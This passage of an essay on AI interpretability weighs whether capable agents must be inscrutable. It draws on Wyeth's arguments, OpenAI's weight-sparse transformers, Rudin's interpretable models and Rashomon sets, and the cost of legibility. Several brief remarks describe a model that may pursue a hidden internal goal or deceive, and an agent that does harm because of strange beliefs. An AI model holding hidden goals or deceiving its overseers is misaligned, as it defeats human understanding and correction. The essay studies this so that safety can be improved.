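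Methods for partly reading neural networks continued to improve. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported word patterns that let them change a model's unspoken reasoning. OpenAI has instead trained weight-sparse transformers, which are networks whose parts have few connections.

This record doesn't support the word "doomed", but it doesn't show that complete explanations are achievable either. Wyeth's inference also has a gap, because trained networks may not be the best programs for their hardware. ARC's example shows that training can miss a better and simpler network even with only ten parameters. Wyeth could therefore be right about the best program and wrong about today's models, or the reverse. The two questions would become more similar if engineers found ways to use nearly all of a network's capacity.

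Gaps in current explanations matter more for some questions than for others. An engineer can correct a mistaken step in a model's reasoning without understanding the rest of the network. Elhage and colleagues hoped to show something stronger, that a model would never deliberately deceive anyone. They thought listing every feature in the model was a promising way to do that, but nobody has such a list for any large language model.

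## What would it cost to keep an agent intelligible?

An engineer who wanted a readable agent might accept a slightly worse one, or pay for a slightly bigger computer. Wyeth's claim is only about the top-scoring program, so it leaves open how much worse or how much bigger. The cost of legibility is the extra hardware an intelligible program needs to match the best program on the original machine:

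$$k^* = \min\Big\{k \ge 1 : \max_{l \in \mathcal{I}} V(l, kM, \mathbf{E}) \ \ge\ \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of intelligible programs, $V$ is the expected score from Russell and Subramanian's definition, and $kM$ is the machine $M$ with $k$ times the speed and memory. A cost of 1 would mean that some intelligible program scores as high as any program on $M$. Wyeth's claim implies only that the cost is above 1, so it would be true whether the cost were 1.001 or a billion.

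The known examples cover almost that whole range. AIXItl has a short, readable outer procedure, but needs about $2^l$ times as much computing time as the programs it matches. ARC's hand-built network for finding the second largest of ten numbers outperformed a trained network but had about 1.7 times as many parameters, so a readable network needs at most about 1.7 times as many parameters to match that trained one.

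Engineers can also measure how much lower a readable program scores on the same machine. In Stockfish's fast test games, the version with hand-written rules was about 93 Elo points weaker.

### Keeping the goals readable

In the comments under *Heresies in the Shadow of the Sequences*, Wyeth made a rough guess that a designer could do about as well as possible by keeping the agent's goals in a separate utility module and designing everything else to pursue them. But he added that this might be fairly expensive, since the agent could need "a somewhat larger computer" to perform equally well.

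A thermostat shows why keeping an agent intelligible can take extra memory and time. One design has a module that rates 20 degrees as the most comfortable temperature, a model that predicts how warm the room will be with the heater on or off, and a planner that picks the option with the better result. Another design turns the heater on below 19.4 degrees. This rule needs less memory and time, but the number 19.4 combines the goal with the heater's delay in warming the room. Someone who wants 18 degrees can change one number in the modular design, but has to work out a new threshold for the simple one.

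In an August 2025 LessWrong discussion about whether AI was always bound to be inscrutable, one participant hoped that researchers could find a similar division inside trained networks. The researchers would then replace the part that sets the goals with a readable one and leave the model of the world unreadable.

Other participants raised two problems with readable goals. First, they do not determine behaviour, because an agent can combine them with strange beliefs. An agent that wants paperclips might believe that it lives in a simulation whose creators will make real paperclips if it does something harmful. Second, the goals have to refer to things in the agent's world model, such as people or kindness. If the model's concept of kindness differs slightly from ours, a goal that looks right will have the wrong meaning. A researcher who works on AIXI called this second problem the very hard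 part, because AIXI's explanations can be any programs, and nothing makes them represent people in a recognisable way.

So readable goals require at least some readable concepts in the world model. That could cost more than the module itself.

### How a readable learner can become unreadable

In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (May 2025), Wyeth examined the hope that someone could make AI safe by writing a beautiful algorithm for intelligence. He pictured a clean program with careful comments explaining how it forms beliefs and makes decisions. He was more tentative than in 2024, calling the essay intuitive speculation and saying the case was not closed.

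Wyeth describes two ways of approaching the best possible method. Programmers approach it from below, by inventing better methods, and mathematicians approach it from above, by proving that no method can beat a certain limit. The two sometimes meet, but never on problems like Blum's. Wyeth suspects that algorithms become very complicated as they approach this limit. They can still start from a simple "kernel" that learns and modifies itself until it looks like noise.

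One of his reasons is his earlier point that simple training algorithms produce complicated networks. Another is that a fully compressed object looks like noise, and he imagines deep knowledge as noise that the right machine can execute.

He applies Legg's theorem, unusually, to language models that have already been trained. A language model can learn from the text in its prompt, and people care how well it does this after training, not during it. So the learner that matters is the finished model, which is extremely complex. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the theorem covers only a learner's starting program, but a complex learner can still be readable.

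His last reason is Blum's speed-up theorem. A commenter under Wyeth's essay gave a simplified account of the proof, in which the faster programs replace long calculations with stored answers. Some of these answers have the form "this program never stops", which may be impossible to prove. The faster programs are longer because they contain this list of plain facts. A reader could understand every entry, even without being able to check it.

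These reasons concern complexity and don't explain why a readable learner would come to rely on unreadable parts, but selection could. If a learner keeps any change that raises its score, it will replace a readable part when it finds an unreadable one that works better. Stockfish's developers followed the same rule when they replaced their hand-written evaluation function with a neural network. A designer could prevent this by rejecting every change that people can't read, but the agent would then lose any improvement those changes would have brought.

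Wyeth concludes that a short starting program may not make an AI any safer. Safety depends on what the system optimises, so a complicated algorithm that optimises the same thing may be about equally safe. A short algorithm doesn't make the goal easy to identify either. A trained language model, for example, may pursue some internal goal other than predicting the next token, and he suspects the simplest learning algorithms have the same problem. He still thinks a deeper understanding of intelligence would help people choose a safer goal, but he sees no safety benefit in competing to write the shortest possible AI.

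A commenter replied that a capable system does not have to be a black box. Programmers can translate small specialised programs into small neural networks and keep much of the programs' structure. The commenter accepted, though, that a system with a transparent structure can still behave unpredictably, and warned that understanding AI systems also helps people make them more powerful.

Another commenter thought that a well-understood design could rule out particular failures, such as letting a tiny chance of an enormous reward dominate the agent's decisions. But safety requires ruling out every serious failure, and someone who understands a system may only learn how it will cause a disaster.

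A third quoted a more pessimistic argument about systems with a fixed, understandable structure that learning fills with content. According to this argument, such a system will either achieve nothing impressive with any realistic amount of computing, or work in ways its designers only think they understand. Similarly, someone could know the laws of physics and the initial state of a universe without understanding the life that develops in it.

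That seems too strong. Programmers who understand Stockfish's search can be sure that the program will consider only legal moves, whatever numbers its network produces. Knowing this fixed structure tells them little about why the program prefers one legal move to another, but it settles some questions about its behaviour.

### Why readable concepts need labels

A commenter under Wyeth's essay asked whether an AI's source code would contain facts like "tyres are usually black". The discussion in August 2025 began with the same question. If the code contains such facts, it will be enormous, because there are many kinds of tyre, some aren't black, and black ones change colour when muddy. If it doesn't, it must be a learning algorithm that discovers them. That algorithm might be short and readable, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. Critics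 of neural networks call that model inscrutable.

Making the model much smaller would not help either. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine per word, and those would also have to store everything else it knew, such as facts about tyres.

Some participants suggested that the format of the learned content could stay readable. Even with a billion concepts, the learner would store each one in a known kind of data structure with a known purpose. One module would turn observations into beliefs, another would choose actions, and researchers could prove theorems about how the modules work together. In a language model, by contrast, the same network handles both knowledge and decisions.

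But a tidy format may be less readable than it looks. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) gives the example of a causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a garden sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram seems easy to understand, but the calculations do not use its labels. With different labels, the same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If the labels were random strings, nobody could tell which of the two it described.

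Wentworth takes interpretability to mean working out what each part of a model corresponds to in the world. He argues that this is as hard for a node in a diagram as for a neuron in a network. A programmer can label a node "tree", but would still have to check that it responds to trees. He sees an advantage in neural networks, because without labels it is obvious that people don't know what the parts correspond to.

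A later commenter agreed with the point but thought the title was too strong. If one method solves a problem with five unlabelled numbers and another needs 5,000, the first is easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, people will understand neither. So Wentworth's argument is strongest for very large systems.

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn (2023) also doubts that a more readable alternative exists, arguing that the difficulty comes mainly from what the model has to learn. On this view, a system that predicts all human writing as well as GPT-4 has to represent most of what people write about, so it will be hard to understand whatever its design.

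1a3orn adds that every known form of general intelligence, including animal brains, uses huge numbers of simple connected units. Brains are even harder to read than artificial networks, because their neurons fire at different times and researchers can't simply copy out the strengths of the connections. The essay compares today's researchers to an astronomer in 1600 who despairs of Tycho Brahe's long tables of observations, which Kepler later used to discover his laws of planetary motion.

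A participant in the 2025 discussion gave another reason why networks have done better than rules. Images and sounds reach a computer as large sets of numbers, and a useful answer is often a set of probabilities. Anything that weighs many pieces of evidence to get from one to the other will probably resemble a large matrix. Someone else replied that people could agree to use a less effective method if it was safer, but they would then need to know how much less effective it was.

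### Restricting how programs are built

Another answer in the discussion drew on computer security. People usually make a complex system secure by restricting how they build it, because it is much harder to build it any way that works and secure it afterwards. Programmers can often prove that a program is secure if they write it in a suitable formal language, but proving this about a finished program from an unknown source can be extremely difficult. For AI, the same approach would mean using only methods that never produce parts as hard to analyse as the Collatz program.

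Others objected that the Collatz rule is less mysterious than this suggests. Mathematicians have proved that for any large enough $n$, at least $n^{0.84}$ of the whole numbers up to $n$ eventually reach 1. Computers have also checked every starting number up to $2^{71}$, which includes every number that fits in 64 bits.

Some restrictions are easy to impose. A programmer can guarantee that the Collatz program stops by adding a counter that ends it after a million steps, although it may then stop without reaching 1. Guaranteeing that everything a learning algorithm produces will be easy to analyse would be much harder, and nobody has shown how to do this for a system as capable as today's language models.

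An older plan restricted how an AI could improve itself. A small team would write the first version with its goals in the code, and prove that each later version would keep those goals. The final version might be unreadable, but people would have a proof of what it was trying to do. Like Schmidhuber's design, the system would have to forgo any improvement that lacked a suitable proof. The participant who described the plan thought it wildly optimistic, but another thought it might become possible if AI systems helped with the proofs.

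### The price of sparse connections

The best measurements of the cost come from language models with most of their connections removed. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron had only a few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept across many neurons.

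The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code about equally well.

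The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One part detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. At the end of the text, the model finds the opening mark, copies that value, and produces the matching mark.

Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens, but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long enough inner list would make the model omit the second closing bracket. It did, and long inner lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

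This is evidence against part of 1a3orn's argument. The sparse and dense models learned from the same kind of data and performed about equally well, but the sparse models had much simpler circuits, so the subject matter alone can't explain the difference.

However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. They expect such models will probably never match the most capable AI systems. One of the researchers later wrote online that the estimate was quite pessimistic, because the team had concentrated on making the method work and had hardly tried to make it efficient.

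Memory is a smaller problem than computation. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, recording its position takes about 11.4 bits on average, so a 16-bit weight takes about 27 bits in total. The extra computation is greater partly because training leaves many neurons unused. Better software for sparse calculations, or a processor designed for them, could reduce it, so the resources needed to keep an agent legible depend on the machine as well as the program.

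The estimate does not give the cost of legibility as defined above. The true cost would be higher if the dense models are far from the best programs for their hardware, as they may be, and lower if there is a better way to build readable models. The sparse models are also only partly readable. Some concepts are still spread over several parts, and the bracket circuit's components have hundreds of other connections, which would make the circuit hard to find without knowing the task. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

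Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how much of a sparse model people could read one weight at a time. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied:

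$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with the weight restored there} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss without the weight} - \text{original loss}}$$

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, the rule recovers 80 per cent of the effect. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75 per cent and apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25 per cent.

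| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same layout, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

One weight in the sparse story model, for example, mattered mainly near words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted". In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a reliable rule. These rules describe when a weight matters but don't explain what it does. Most weights had no reliable rule even in the sparse models, though some of those may make sense only in combination with others.

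Engineers may be able to lose less performance by making only part of a system sparse. The sparse story model has a sparse core but a dense final stage, and according to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, this loses less performance than making everything sparse. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with links that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change through a link, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. Gao and colleagues suggest building sparse counterparts that cover only important behaviour, such as deception, so that the dense model could keep doing the ordinary work.

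### When many models are almost as good as the best

For some problems, a readable model seems to be as accurate as an unreadable one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy always requires giving up interpretability. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, and its owner keeps the formula secret.

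A program called CORELS found a model with only three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the model was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin adds that standard machine learning methods do no better at this task.

In such cases, the work is mainly in finding the model. CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule, and trying every possible list of rules could take longer than the age of the universe. Mathematical shortcuts reduced the search to less than a minute. A person can then apply the three rules without a computer.

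An easier approach is to keep the unreadable model and train a second one to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation must sometimes be wrong, since a perfect one could replace the original. The explanation can also give the wrong reasons for a correct prediction. For example, a model that uses only age and criminal record may make predictions that correlate with race. An explanation that uses race could then match most of those predictions while misdescribing how the model works.

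Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a general reason why simple models often do well. They study the set of all models that perform almost as well as the best one:

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of models being considered, $\hat{L}$ is a model's error on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the best model, and $\theta$ is the extra error people will accept. If the best model has an error of 10 per cent and $\theta$ is 1 percentage point, the set includes every model with an error of at most 11 per cent. They call this the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes.

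If many models are nearly optimal, at least one of them is probably simple. Suppose that, of 100,000 models, 1,000 are nearly optimal and 526 are simple. If the simple ones are spread at random, the chance that none of them is nearly optimal is only about 0.5 per cent. If only 100 models are nearly optimal, about 5,200 must be simple for the chance to be similarly low.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample, so they prove a similar result by assuming instead that every complex model has a simple one close to it and that small changes to a model cause only small changes in its error. A large enough region of good models must then contain a simple one. Similarly, if a city has a bus stop at every corner of a 400-metre grid, any circle with a radius of more than 283 metres must contain a stop.

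Researchers usually can't measure the whole set of nearly optimal models, but if several very different learning methods reach about the same accuracy, the set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. Semenova and colleagues also examined 52 public data sets. As they allowed more complex models, the error of the best one fell and then levelled off, while nearly optimal models became a smaller share of the total. The point where the error levelled off was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

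If the argument applied to agents, Wyeth's claim could be true but matter little in practice, because an engineer could give up a tiny amount of performance and get a program that people understand.

It may not extend that far. The successful examples mostly use tables with columns such as age and number of previous offences. People chose those columns and know what they mean, so they have already done the work that Wentworth considers the core of interpretability. A system that starts with pixels or sound has to find useful features for itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major advantage in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

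An agent may also need far more information than three rules can hold. If a program counts as simple when it can be described in a million bits, the random-sample argument works only if nearly optimal programs make up at least about one in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ of all the programs that fill the 8-megabyte computer's 67 million bits of memory. This means that good performance can't depend on more than about a million bits of specific information. A machine that has to give out numbers from the city telephone directory as soon as it starts needs 23 million bits, so no simple program can do the job, although a program that contains the directory could still be readable.

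In practice, keeping a model readable can even make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, using messy records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1 per cent. But readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data and correct false assumptions, and the most accurate predictors they eventually found were simple ones.

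Something similar could happen with neural networks. A participant in another online discussion argued that a restriction such as sparsity reduces performance only when it stops a network from learning the real structure of its subject. If researchers discovered that structure and built it in, the network might become both more readable and more capable. One of the sparse-model researchers, however, doubted that understanding a language model would make AI much more efficient, and expected the same effort to achieve more if spent directly on improving performance.
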